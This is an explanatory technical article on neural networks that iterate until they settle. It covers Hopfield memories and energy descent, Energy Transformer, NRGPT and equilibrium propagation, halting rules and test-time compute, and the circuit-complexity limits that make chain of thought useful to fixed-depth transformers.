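# Neural networks that run until they settle: attractor dynamics, fixed-depth transformers and adaptive computation

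## What it means for a network to run until it settles

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function maps example inputs to the right outputs. After training, the weights stay fixed while the network processes new inputs. Most networks compute in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights and passes on a new list. A forward pass is one run from the input through the last layer, and the network's depth is the number of layers in that run. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, engineers choose the depth before training starts. A 64-layer transformer applies 64 layers to every token (a word or piece of a word), whether the token is part of a greeting or a proof.

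Another family of networks has no set depth. Each network holds a state, a list of numbers, and applies the same update to it repeatedly until the state stops changing. Then it decodes the state into an answer. The idea goes back to John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory, and it drew new attention in 2025 and 2026, when small networks of this type began to solve hard puzzles. The design is appealing because the amount of computation can depend on the question, but it doesn't guarantee that the amount will vary or that the answer will be right once the state has settled.

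### One update, applied many times

Write x for the query, z for the state and f for the update. A looped network is one that applies the same layers, with the same weights, many times. It computes

z(k+1) = f(z(k); x)

for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, from a starting state z(0) that often consists of random numbers. In most recent designs the query x enters at every step, so the problem stays in view however long the run lasts.

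A network with two layers can apply them thousands of times in one run, so it is more useful to count effective layers, meaning the number of layer applications in a run, including repeats. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) describes a Sudoku network with only two distinct layers. Each iteration of its outer loop runs both layers 21 times, which makes 42 effective layers, and 1,024 iterations make 43,008.

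A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged, so that z* = f(z*; x). The residual, ‖f(z; x) − z‖, is the size of the change that one more update would make. It is zero exactly when z is a fixed point, so it is the natural measure of how far a run has converged.

Only some fixed points are attractors, meaning that nearby states move towards them under repeated updates. For example, squaring leaves both 0 and 1 unchanged, but only 0 is an attractor. Repeated squaring takes 0.99 towards 0, while 1.01 grows without limit. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states that lead to it, so the basin of 0 is every number between −1 and 1.

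An update can also have a fixed point that no run reaches from any other starting state. For example, rotating a disc by a quarter turn leaves the centre in place, but repeating the rotation moves every other point through the same four positions forever. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a fixed point for any continuous update that keeps the state inside a closed, bounded, convex region, but it does not guarantee that repeated updates converge to one. Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction between existence and convergence in *Reasoning on the Simplex*.

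Trained networks rarely reach an exact fixed point in the time available. Huang and colleagues therefore also use "attractor" for a small set of states that the network keeps revisiting, provided nearby states move towards the set.

A network that has settled may still have the wrong answer. A Sudoku network can settle on a grid with two 7s in one column, and further updates will not change the grid. This state is a spurious attractor, meaning an attractor that decodes to a wrong answer. The residual is as small there as at the correct solution, so a small residual doesn't show that the answer is right.

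### How many steps settling takes

If each update multiplies the residual by a constant a between 0 and 1, then after n updates the residual is aⁿ times its starting value. Cutting it to 1% of that value takes ln(0.01)/ln(a) updates, rounded up, which is 7 updates at a = 0.5, 90 at a = 0.95 and 459 at a = 0.99.

The theory behind the example is a standard result about contractions, which are updates that multiply the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor a < 1. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, every starting state leads to it, and the residual after i steps is at most aⁱ times the initial one. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) restates this result for looped transformers.

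In a trained network, the weights and the query together determine *a*. If *a* is 0.5 on an easy puzzle and 0.95 on a hard one, a network that stops when the residual has fallen to 1% takes 7 steps on the easy puzzle and 90 on the hard one. If *a* is the same for every query, the network always takes the same number of steps, and stopping early has no advantage over running for a fixed number. Settling networks can therefore match effort to difficulty only if *a*, or its messier counterpart in real networks, varies with the difficulty of the query.

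Slow convergence also makes a small residual weaker evidence that the network is near its fixed point. For a contraction with factor a, the distance to the fixed point is at most the residual divided by 1 − a, a bound that Huang and colleagues derive for the neighbourhood of an attractor. A residual of 0.01 therefore guarantees a distance of at most 0.02 when a = 0.5, but only 0.2 when a = 0.95. The slower run can appear to have settled while it is still some distance from the fixed point. Even being very close to the attractor guarantees correct output only if the attractor itself decodes to the right answer, with enough margin that a small error in the state does not change a cell.

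Movahedi and colleagues report that real networks, unlike the example, have no guaranteed contraction factor, and that on some inputs the state oscillates in a small region without converging. A very strong contraction severely limits what the network can compute, so engineers wouldn't want one.

### Energy, and why going downhill rules out cycles

An energy is a number assigned to a network state or candidate answer, with lower numbers for better ones. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe it as a compatibility score and inference as an attempt to reduce it. For Sudoku, the energy could be the number of pairs of equal digits that share a row, column or box, so a correct grid scores zero. This count changes in whole-number steps, so it has no slope to follow. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster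 than Looped Models*, make the energy smooth by giving each cell a probability for each digit.

With a smooth energy E(z; x), the obvious way to improve a state is to move it downhill:

z(k+1) = z(k) − α∇E(z(k); x)

Here the gradient ∇E points in the direction in which the energy rises fastest, and α is the step size. This is a looped update with f(z; x) = z − α∇E(z; x). Its fixed points are the states where the gradient is zero, and its residual is α times the length of the gradient. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) builds its network around a noisy version of this rule.

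If every step lowers the energy unless the network is already at a fixed point, the network cannot cycle endlessly, because a cycle would return it to its starting state and therefore to the same energy. This argument requires that the query and weights stay constant, that the steps contain no randomness, and that α is small enough. Hoover and colleagues state the guarantee for their own network in continuous time, the limit of infinitely small steps.

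If the steps are too large, the state may never settle. For example, the energy E = ½z² has gradient z, so each update turns z into (1 − α)z. With α = 0.5 each step halves the state, and with α = 0.05 each step multiplies it by 0.95, which gives the earlier 7-step and 90-step runs. With α = 2 the state flips between z and −z forever, at constant energy. In general, if the gradient never changes by more than L times the distance moved, any positive α below 2/L lowers the energy at every step until the gradient is zero.

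Even under these conditions, the state may never settle, because its energy could keep falling forever. This is one reason Chen and colleagues project their states onto a sphere. The state could also settle in a shallow local minimum that decodes to a wrong answer. To escape such minima, Chen and colleagues add randomness to the search, as do Hoover and colleagues, so neither group can strictly guarantee that energy never rises.

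An attractor network does not need an energy function. Suppose each update rotates a point by a quarter turn around the origin and halves its distance from it. Every starting point spirals in to the origin, so the origin is an attractor whose basin is the whole plane. These steps do not follow the slope of any surface, because a surface cannot fall all the way round a circle and return to its starting height. The distance to the origin shrinks at every step, but computing it requires knowing the end point in advance, so it is useless as a score during the run.

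Most looped networks need not have an energy function, because training shapes f directly and nothing forces f to be the gradient of a scalar function. Hopfield's network does have an energy, because its connections are symmetric. An energy is useful in practice because it lets a user compare two settled states and keep the better one, whereas a residual only shows that both have settled.

### Running longer, and stopping at the right time

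Test-time compute is the computation a trained network uses to answer a query. Discussions of it often conflate two properties that Movahedi and colleagues distinguish as flexibility and adaptivity. A flexible network can run for more or fewer steps. Any looped network is flexible, since an operator can set it to run 64 iterations even if training used 16. But it then runs all 64 on every query, including trivial ones.

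In adaptive computation, the system itself sets the amount of test-time compute for each query. This requires a halting rule, a test for when the network should stop iterating. Movahedi and colleagues stop the network when the residual falls below a threshold. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, instead train an extra output to estimate the value of halting now relative to continuing. Hoover and colleagues stop the network when the energy is as low as that of known solutions. In practice, the number of steps is also capped in case a run never passes the test.

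Many looped models have the first property without the second, because their designers fix the number of loops or draw it at random. A halting rule can also stop runs that were about to succeed or keep running when the answer will not change. Huang and colleagues point out that more test-time compute sometimes brings diminishing returns or even lower accuracy.

There are three main ways to spend more at test time:

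- Depth scaling runs one trajectory for more iterations. The steps have to happen one after another, so the wait grows with the depth.
- Breadth scaling runs several trajectories from different starting states and chooses among their answers, for instance by majority vote, lowest residual or lowest energy. The runs can go in parallel. They help when the right attractor exists but some starting states lie outside its basin.
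- Chain of thought is intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. Each written token costs another forward pass, so the computation grows along the text while the depth per token stays the same.

The total computation is proportional to the number of trajectories multiplied by the number of iterations in each. On Sudoku, Huang and colleagues ran 128 trajectories of 64 iterations each, for a total of 344,064 layer applications per puzzle, though no single trajectory was deeper than 2,688 effective layers.

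Step counts are a poor way to compare different designs. An iteration takes more computation in a large network than in a small one, and a step down a learned energy function requires computing the function's gradient as well as its value. Comparisons usually count FLOPs instead, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers.

### The shared puzzles

Much of the recent evidence comes from a few sets of puzzles whose answers are easy to check and whose difficulty varies a lot. The standard score is exact accuracy, the share of puzzles in which every cell of the answer is right. This is a harsh measure, because a model that had a 99% chance of getting each of 81 cells right, independently, would solve only about 44% of its grids.

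Wang and colleagues introduced Sudoku-Extreme, a set of 9×9 puzzles with unique solutions. They pooled about 1.1 million easy puzzles with 3.1 million that enthusiasts consider exceptionally hard, and split the pool so that no test puzzle is a disguised copy of a training puzzle. A good conventional solver backtracks from a guess 22 times per puzzle on average, compared with 0.45 times for a recent handmade collection. The training set has only 1,000 puzzles, and the test set has 422,786. Researchers usually augment the training set by relabelling digits and rearranging blocks of rows or columns, which keeps the puzzles valid. Huang and colleagues added 1,000 variants of each puzzle and trained on 1,001,000 boards.

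Maze-Hard, from the same paper by Wang and colleagues, has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes on a 30×30 grid. The task is to mark a shortest path from start to goal, which is always longer than 110 steps. According to Huang and colleagues, who call the set Maze-1k, most of its mazes have several equally short paths but the data record only one, so a network can find a shortest path and still be marked wrong. They found that networks trained on it gained nothing from longer runs, or got slightly worse.

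Their replacement, Maze-Unique, keeps the same grid and number of mazes but uses only mazes with a single path between any two cells. The paths are slightly longer on average (about 120 steps compared with 114), and running the network longer did help here. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) uses Maze-Unique for the same reason. When only one path exists, a route is valid and optimal if and only if it exactly matches the recorded answer.

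High scores on these sets deserve some caution. Hoover and colleagues wrote an energy function by hand, with one distinct weight value for Sudoku-Extreme and three for Maze-Unique, and it solved every test puzzle in both. Repeatedly filling in dead ends is enough to solve Maze-Unique, and this requires checking only a cell's immediate neighbours. Maze-Hard requires more because choosing the shortest of several routes depends on quantities the grid doesn't show, such as each cell's distance to the goal.

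## The Hopfield network: recalling a memory by descending an energy

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), Hopfield designed his network as a memory that could retrieve an item from any large enough part of its content. A computer normally retrieves an item by its address. His example is the citation of a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should be enough to retrieve the full reference, and ideally the memory should also cope with the misspelling "Vannier". Each memory is an attractor, and the network recalls it by starting from a state set by the fragment and running until it reaches that attractor.

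### Units, weights and storage

The network has N units, each either on or off. Hopfield mostly wrote these values as 1 and 0. He also considered +1 and −1, which simplify the arithmetic and double the amount the network can store at a given accuracy. The value of unit i is zᵢ. Each pair of units i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ, which is the same in both directions (wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ), and no unit connects to itself.

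To store a pattern ξ, which is a list of N values of +1 or −1, the designer adds ξᵢξⱼ to each weight. Units that agree in the pattern get a more positive weight, and units that disagree get a more negative one. With several patterns the weights are sums:

wᵢⱼ = ξᵢ¹ξⱼ¹ + ξᵢ²ξⱼ² + … + ξᵢⁿξⱼⁿ

This is a Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. It needs no training loop because each pattern is added to the weights only once.

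During recall, the units update one at a time in random order. Unit i adds up its input, hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼzⱼ, and sets its state zᵢ to the sign of hᵢ. If hᵢ is zero, the state stays the same. Recall ends when no unit would change.

The query sets only the network's starting state, so a unit that starts with the right value can later flip to the wrong one. Hopfield suggested that a hardware version should hold the known bits fixed and let only the others change.

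### Why no update raises the energy

The energy of a state is

E(z) = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

A pair of units lowers the energy when their values agree and the weight is positive, or when they disagree and the weight is negative. If unit i changes by Δzᵢ while the others stay fixed, the energy changes by −Δzᵢhᵢ. A unit flips only to match the sign of its input, so Δzᵢ and hᵢ have the same sign and the energy falls. Each flip changes zᵢ by 2, so the drop is 2|hᵢ|. Because every flip lowers the energy, the network can't return to a state it has left. There are only 2ᴺ states, so every run must stop.

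The proof needs symmetric weights. Without them, a network may never settle, for example if unit 1 copies unit 2 while unit 2 takes the opposite of unit 1. Yet when Hopfield simulated 30 units with random asymmetric weights, the network usually reached a stable state. Occasionally it alternated between two states or wandered among a small group of similar ones. Each run reached its long-term behaviour within about four updates per unit.

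In *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, Hopfield (1984) replaced the binary units with ones whose output varies smoothly with their input, and let the network evolve in continuous time. If the weights are symmetric, an energy again falls until the network stops. When the response curve is steep, the stable states correspond one to one with those of the binary network. As the curve flattens, the network loses its memories even if its weights stay the same, because the energy minima move inward and disappear one after another until only the state with every output at zero is left.

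### An eight-unit example

In a network of eight units that stores one pattern, every weight is +1 or −1. If k units are wrong, the overlap between the state and the pattern is m = 8 − 2k, and the energy is (8 − m²)/2. The input to each unit is its stored value multiplied by m − 1 if the unit is right, or by m + 1 if it is wrong.

With one wrong unit, m is 6 and the energy is −14. The wrong unit's input is 7 times its stored value, so it flips to that value when updated. The energy falls to −28, and nothing changes after that. With three wrong units, the energy starts at +2 and falls to −4, −14 and −28 as they flip. The correct units never flip, so the order of the updates doesn't matter.

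| Wrong units at the start | Energy, from the start to the end | Where the network settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14, −28 | Stored pattern |
| 2 | −4, −14, −28 | Stored pattern |
| 3 | +2, −4, −14, −28 | Stored pattern |
| 4 | +4, +2, −4, −14, −28 | Depends on which unit updates first |
| 5 | +2, −4, −14, −28 | Inverted pattern |

With five wrong units, m is −2 and every unit's input has the opposite sign to its stored value. The three correct units flip, and the network settles with all eight wrong. Flipping every unit leaves each product zᵢzⱼ unchanged, so the inverted pattern has the same energy as the original, −28. It is a spurious attractor for a user who wanted the stored pattern. Running the network from several starting states and keeping the lowest-energy result would not help, because energy can't distinguish the stored pattern from its inverse.

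Four wrong units is the borderline case. Whichever unit updates first will flip, and that flip decides the outcome. If all eight units update together, they all flip, and on the next update they all flip back. The energy proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only updates made one at a time.

The harder query needs three flips and the easier one needs one, so the number of flips adapts to the query. Whether the amount of computation also adapts depends on the order in which the computer checks the units. In a fixed order, one sweep of eight checks corrects either query and a second sweep confirms that nothing else changes, so both queries take 16 checks. In a random order, correcting one wrong unit takes 8 checks on average, and correcting three takes about 15.

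### Several memories in one network

When a network stores many patterns, each adds some noise to the recall of the others. Hopfield estimated that with 10 random patterns in 100 units, each unit of a stored pattern has about a 0.9% chance of being pushed to the wrong value. At that rate, about 40% of the patterns should be perfectly stable, and in his simulation about 60% were. With 5 patterns, almost all were stable. With 15, about half drifted to a stable state with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended up in states quite different from the stored pattern. He put the practical limit at about 0.15N patterns for a network of N units. Adding many more makes all of them irretrievable.

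Hopfield also measured where runs end. With 5 patterns in 30 units, there are ten intended attractors, counting the inverted patterns. About 85% of random starting states led to one of these ten, and another 5% ended very close to one. The remaining 10% settled on stable states with no obvious meaning. Some of the ten attracted about 20 times as many runs as others. When Hopfield started the network from a damaged memory that differed from the nearest stored memory in at most 5 units, it reached that stored memory more than 90% of the time. When 12 units differed, the rate fell to 20%, twice what would be expected by chance.

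### How long recall can take

The energy argument shows that a run ends, and it also gives a limit on the number of flips. If the weights are whole numbers no larger than M in size, the energy lies between −MN(N−1)/2 and +MN(N−1)/2. Each flip lowers it by at least 2, so a run has at most MN(N−1)/2 flips. For the eight-unit network the limit is 28, although no run there takes more than 4.

Under Hebbian storage, no weight can exceed the number of stored patterns. A network of 100 units with 15 patterns therefore stops within 74,250 flips from any starting state, even though it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. The limit is polynomial, growing like a fixed power of the number of units.

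Recall is much faster than this when the network starts near a memory. Komlós and Paturi (1988) proved in *Convergence results in an associative memory model* that when n units store fewer than n/(4 log n) random patterns, each memory has a basin whose radius is a fixed fraction of n, so the network can correct errors in up to that fraction of its units. Recall time grows only as log log n, which is about 1.5 for a hundred units and 2.6 for a million.

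If the weights can be arbitrarily large, the polynomial limit no longer applies, and some networks take exponentially long to settle. Haken and Luby (1988), in *Steepest Descent Can Take Exponential Time for Symmetric Connection Networks*, constructed a family of such networks for the rule that always makes the flip with the largest drop in energy. Haken, in *Connectionist Networks that Need Exponential Time to Stabilize*, constructed a network that takes exponentially many steps regardless of the order in which the units change. The construction embeds a binary counter in the network. A counter with k bits passes through 2ᵏ values, so a few extra units can double the length of the run.

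Goles and Martinez (1989), in *Exponential Transient Classes of Symmetric Neural Networks for Synchronous and Sequential Updating*, gave explicit figures for another family of networks. With n units, the run before settling can last at least 2^(n/3) steps if all units update together, and at least 2^(n/6) if they update in sequence. For 300 units updating in sequence, that is about 10¹⁵ steps. The networks still end up either at a fixed point or alternating between two states.

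Alejandro Schäffer and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1991 that finding a stable state of a symmetric network is complete for PLS, the class of problems whose goal is to find a solution that no small change can improve. A fast method for finding stable states of arbitrary symmetric networks, even one that doesn't run the network, would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class.

We can't infer much from these worst cases about how running times are distributed over ordinary queries. But they show that a guarantee of convergence doesn't ensure that a network will settle in a practical amount of time. The same proof can cover two symmetric networks of the same size, one of which settles in a few steps while the other would take too long for any computer to finish. Networks with small whole-number weights, however, can't take exponentially long.

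The weights can encode an optimization problem instead of memories. In 1985 Hopfield and David Tank chose them so that low-energy states represented short tours in the travelling salesman problem.

### One update has the form of attention

The link between Hopfield networks and transformers comes from a later change to the energy. *Energy Transformer* (Hoover, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers made the energy drop more sharply around each stored pattern, which raised the number of patterns a network can hold from roughly proportional to N to exponential in N. These networks are called dense associative memories or modern Hopfield networks.

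In one version the state z is a list of real numbers, the memories are fixed vectors ξ¹ to ξⁿ, and the energy is

E(z) = −(1/β) log Σₛ exp(β ξˢ·z) + ½‖z‖²

The dot product ξˢ·z measures how well the state matches memory s, and β sets how strongly the best match dominates. The gradient of this energy is z minus a weighted average of the memories. A downhill step of size α = 1 therefore replaces the state with that average:

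z(k+1) = Σₛ pₛξˢ, where pₛ = exp(β ξˢ·z(k)) / Σᵣ exp(β ξʳ·z(k))

This step never raises the energy, even though it is large. The logarithmic term is concave, so replacing it with its tangent at the current state gives a bowl-shaped function that lies on or above the true energy and touches it at that state. The update moves to the bottom of the bowl, where the true energy can be no higher than it was before the step.

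Attention moves information between tokens in a transformer. Each token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The network compares one token's query with the keys of the others, turns the resulting scores into weights with the same exponential formula, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Ramsauer and colleagues pointed out in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2021) that this is the Hopfield update above, with the query as the state and the keys as the memories. The correspondence is exact if the values are the keys or a fixed linear transformation of them.

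How close a single update gets to a memory depends on β. If the state is a single number and the two memories are +1 and −1, the update simplifies to z(k+1) = tanh(βz(k)). Starting from 0.3 with β = 8, one update reaches 0.98 and recall is practically finished. With β = 2, the first update reaches only 0.54, and three more are needed to come within 0.01 of the fixed point at about 0.96. With β = 0.5, the state shrinks towards 0, an equal blend of the two memories, and further updates recover neither.

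### What this says about a stack of layers

The correspondence implies that one attention operation, with its keys held constant, does what one step of memory retrieval would do. It doesn't follow, for several reasons, that a 64-layer transformer takes 64 steps towards an attractor.

Each layer of a transformer computes new keys from the tokens as updated by the previous layer, so the keys are not fixed memories. Hoover, Liang and colleagues stress that a modern Hopfield network can apply its update repeatedly only if the keys are constant. A transformer also adds the output of attention to the existing state, whereas the Hopfield update replaces the state. Adding the output amounts to descending the energy without its ½‖z‖² term, and that energy can keep falling indefinitely as the state z grows unless something else limits its size.

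A transformer's weights also differ from layer to layer. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) interprets each attention or feed-forward operation as a single gradient step on an energy. Even if this description fits every layer exactly, layers with different weights generally have different energies, and a step that lowers one energy can raise another.

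For example, suppose the first of two layers moves the state z halfway towards +1, which lowers the energy ½(z − 1)², and the second moves it halfway towards −1, which lowers ½(z + 1)². As the two layers repeat, z converges to a cycle between 1/3 and −1/3. In this cycle, each layer lowers its own energy from 0.89 to 0.22, and the other layer then raises it back to 0.89.

Sharing the weights across layers removes this obstacle but doesn't guarantee convergence. Hoover, Liang and colleagues write that there is no reason to expect a transformer with tied weights to reach a fixed point. To guarantee convergence, a designer has to start from the energy and derive the layer from it.

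### Energy Transformer: a guaranteed fixed point and twelve steps

Energy Transformer replaces the stack of transformer blocks with one block that runs repeatedly, and the block's update comes from the gradient of a single energy for all the tokens together. One part of the energy is low when the tokens' queries match other tokens' keys. The other part is low when each token resembles some of the memories stored in the weights, and the gradient of this part replaces the usual feed-forward layers.

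Because the keys now change along with the queries, the gradient of the attention energy has two terms. The first is ordinary attention, which compares a token's query with the other tokens' keys. In the second, which a standard transformer lacks, the other tokens' queries act on the token's own key. Without this second term, repeated updates might not lower the energy, but including it doubles the arithmetic in attention. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard size, keeps the energy from falling without limit, so in continuous time the network must approach a fixed point.

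Hoover, Liang and colleagues tested the design on images with half of their 16×16-pixel patches hidden. The network filled in textures such as dog fur well, but it struggled with global structure and failed to draw both eyes on a white dog. Early in the run, nearly all the useful signal came from attention, which carried information from visible patches to hidden ones. Later, the memory term took over and sharpened the result. The theory guarantees a fixed point, but the network ran for 12 steps on every image, whether or not it had reached that point.

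Energy Transformer reports its strongest results in graph classification, where the network had the highest accuracy on seven of eight datasets. For that task, the network stacked several blocks, each with its own layer normalisation, so these results come from a sequence of different blocks instead of one long energy descent.

### NRGPT: one energy per token

Energy Transformer fills gaps using the tokens on both sides, but a language model has to predict each token from the earlier ones alone. Hiding later tokens from Energy Transformer's attention breaks the guarantee that the energy falls. *NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each token its own energy, which depends on that token and the ones before it.

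All the tokens move at the same time, so earlier tokens can reshape the surface under a later one and raise its energy for a while. But the first token has no earlier tokens to disturb it, so it has to settle. The second token then descends a fixed surface and settles too, and the same argument applies to each later token in turn. The proof restricts the matrix that scales each step, and Dehmamy and colleagues say that the restricted versions don't necessarily perform best. They ran one such version for 30 steps on nested arithmetic problems. Every token ended with a lower energy than it started with, although in many cases the energy rose before it fell.

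In ordinary use NRGPT, like Energy Transformer, runs for a fixed number of steps. Changes in energy are an unreliable signal for stopping it adaptively, because all the tokens move together. Dehmamy and colleagues explain that the network could stop once the energy or its gradient stopped changing if all the earlier tokens were held fixed, but it would then have to process the tokens one after another. This is a serious limitation for language, because processing tokens in parallel makes transformers fast to train.

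Using an energy also makes the model's predictions less accurate. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, an ordinary 12-layer transformer with 124 million weights reached a validation loss of 2.92, where lower is better. A recurrent transformer that applied one layer 12 times scored 3.45 with 85 million weights, and NRGPT scored 3.47 with 90 million. At that size, most of the increase in loss seems to come from repeating a single layer rather than from the energy. In a second comparison, all three models had about 125 million weights, and the recurrent transformer and NRGPT ran for 6 steps. The ordinary transformer scored 2.93, the recurrent transformer 3.08 and NRGPT 3.30. The 0.22 gap between the last two means NRGPT gave the correct next token about 20% less probability on average. Each NRGPT step also takes up to twice as much computation as a step of a recurrent transformer with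 the same number of weights.

### Convergent Energy Transformer: running to equilibrium

Of these three designs, only the Convergent Energy Transformer is built to run until it reaches equilibrium. Høier, Kerjan and Scellier trained it to complete masked images with a method that requires this property, as they report in *Training a Convergent Energy Transformer with Equilibrium Propagation* (2026). They describe the original Energy Transformer as designed for only a small number of steps.

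Equilibrium propagation trains a network by comparing two settled states. The network first settles on an answer. A small push then moves the output towards the correct answer, and the network settles again. Each weight changes according to how the activity of the units it connects differs between the two states, so the method needs no separate backward pass through the network. If the network had not finished settling the first time, part of that difference would come from the unfinished settling rather than the push, making the weight changes inaccurate. The method appeals to designers of analogue hardware because a physical circuit can do the settling.

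In Energy Transformer, the image only sets the starting state, as the query does in Hopfield's memory. The version of the convergent energy in *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) includes a term that pulls each token towards its encoded input for as long as the network runs, so the input shapes the energy surface as well as the starting point. This version has no layer normalisation, and its attention and memory terms can grow as fast as the term that holds the state in place. The energy therefore has a lowest point only if the weights in the attention and memory terms are small enough.

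A network defined by its equilibrium may not have to iterate to find it. In *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model*, Kendall (2026) trained a network of model neurons with five hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits. The network typically took about 50 iterations to come close to settling. Kendall also derived a rule that computes a settled state layer by layer in a single forward pass, both for this network and for deep energy-based networks. However, the rule requires the right initial conditions at the first layer, and these depend on the equilibrium itself.

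## Transformers and chain of thought: fixed depth per token, variable number of tokens

Energy Transformer and NRGPT repeat the same update, in practice a set number of times. Today's language models, by contrast, have a fixed depth per token but write a variable number of tokens. A 64-layer model applies 6,400 layers in sequence to write 100 tokens, and 640,000 to write 10,000.

In practice, the amount of computation a transformer uses therefore varies from question to question. It is fixed only for a single forward pass over an input of a given length. The limits of that single pass explain why writing intermediate text helps a model.

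### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a list of instructions for rearranging them. Each instruction is a permutation, such as "swap the first and third cups" or "move every cup one place to the right and the last cup to the front". The task is to find the final order of the cups. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so the current one takes 7 bits to store.

Applying 128 permutations one after another takes 128 steps. Combining neighbouring pairs is faster, because two permutations in a row have the same effect as some single permutation. Each round of pairing halves the number of permutations, so 7 rounds reduce 128 to 1, and the pairs within a round can be combined at the same time. This works because the permutations can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in order. Doubling the length of the list adds only one round.

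A network with a fixed number of rounds has to combine more permutations at a time as the list grows. With two rounds and 128 permutations, it would have to combine 12 at a time, since 11 × 11 is less than 128. A table listing the result for every sequence of 12 permutations would have 120¹² entries, or about 9 × 10²⁴. With 1,024 permutations, the network would have to combine 32 at a time, and the table would have about 3 × 10⁶⁶ entries.

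Some tasks of this kind can be solved by much better methods than a lookup table. With only two cups, each instruction either swaps them or does nothing, so you can just count the swaps and check whether the total is odd. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for five cups. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that with five or more cups, the task is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹.

### What one pass can compute

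Complexity theorists describe such limits using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. The pairing method for the cups is a circuit of this kind.

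TC⁰ contains the problems solvable by constant-depth circuits whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with n. These circuits can use threshold gates, which take any number of inputs and test whether at least k of them are 1. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most researchers believe that NC¹ also contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

In a transformer reading n tokens, one attention operation averages up to n numbers. Threshold gates can do this in constant depth if each number has few enough bits, so a fixed number of layers has a fixed total depth. Using this idea, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that the numbers inside the network have at most a constant multiple of log n bits, and that its feed-forward parts need only a modest amount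 of memory. For an input of a million tokens, log n is about 20 bits, which is enough to point to any position. Chiang (2024) extended the result in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* to precision far beyond anything practical.

Such a fixed-depth transformer cannot track five cups for lists of every length unless TC⁰ = NC¹. If it could, the task would be in TC⁰, and so would every problem in NC¹, since they all reduce to it.

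If the number of bits stays constant as the input grows, the impossibility doesn't depend on any conjecture. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists results that place these transformers in AC⁰, a class of constant-depth circuits without threshold gates. AC⁰ circuits can't compute whether the number of 1s in a long input is odd. The cup task includes this problem, because each 1 can stand for swapping the first two cups and each 0 for leaving the row alone.

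Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their theorem concerns exact solutions and sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may still solve the task easily when n is small. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that reads its own output, as a language model does when it writes a chain of thought.

### Whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ

The condition "unless TC⁰ = NC¹" apparently still stands, although AI systems settled several famous conjectures in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta described the question of whether TC⁰ equals PTIME, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time, as open. A proof that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ would have settled that question too, because NC¹ lies inside PTIME. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) adds that strong lower bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three.

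Later AI results on related questions don't settle whether TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from October, and none of their titles concerns TC⁰ and NC¹. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson explains that VP and VNP concern circuits that add and multiply. The result doesn't separate TC⁰ from NC¹, and P ≠ NP itself was still unproved when Aaronson wrote.

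*OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports another advance, the first proof that a problem of a certain natural kind needs Boolean circuits of more than linear size. The problem is to decide whether all the items in a list are different. But a constant-depth circuit can solve it by comparing every pair at once, so the problem is in TC⁰ and can't separate TC⁰ from NC¹. Separating them would require a problem in NC¹ that no constant-depth circuit with polynomially many gates can solve.

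### Adding layers as the input grows

The pairing method suggests that a transformer could track the cups if its depth grew with log n, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved this in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. Their looped network repeats a block of 8 layers once per round of pairing and then applies 9 final layers. The same weights work for lists of any length. If each layer can have its own weights, 4 layers per round plus 5 more are enough.

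| Permutations | Rounds of pairing | Effective layers, looped network | Layers, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7 | 65 | 33 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 89 | 45 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 169 | 85 |

By the same formula, an ordinary transformer could handle a list of up to 64 permutations with 32 layers, 16,384 with 64 layers, and 262,144 with 80 layers. So even with the TC⁰ limit, a large model could track the cups over a fairly long list in one pass. The formula shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

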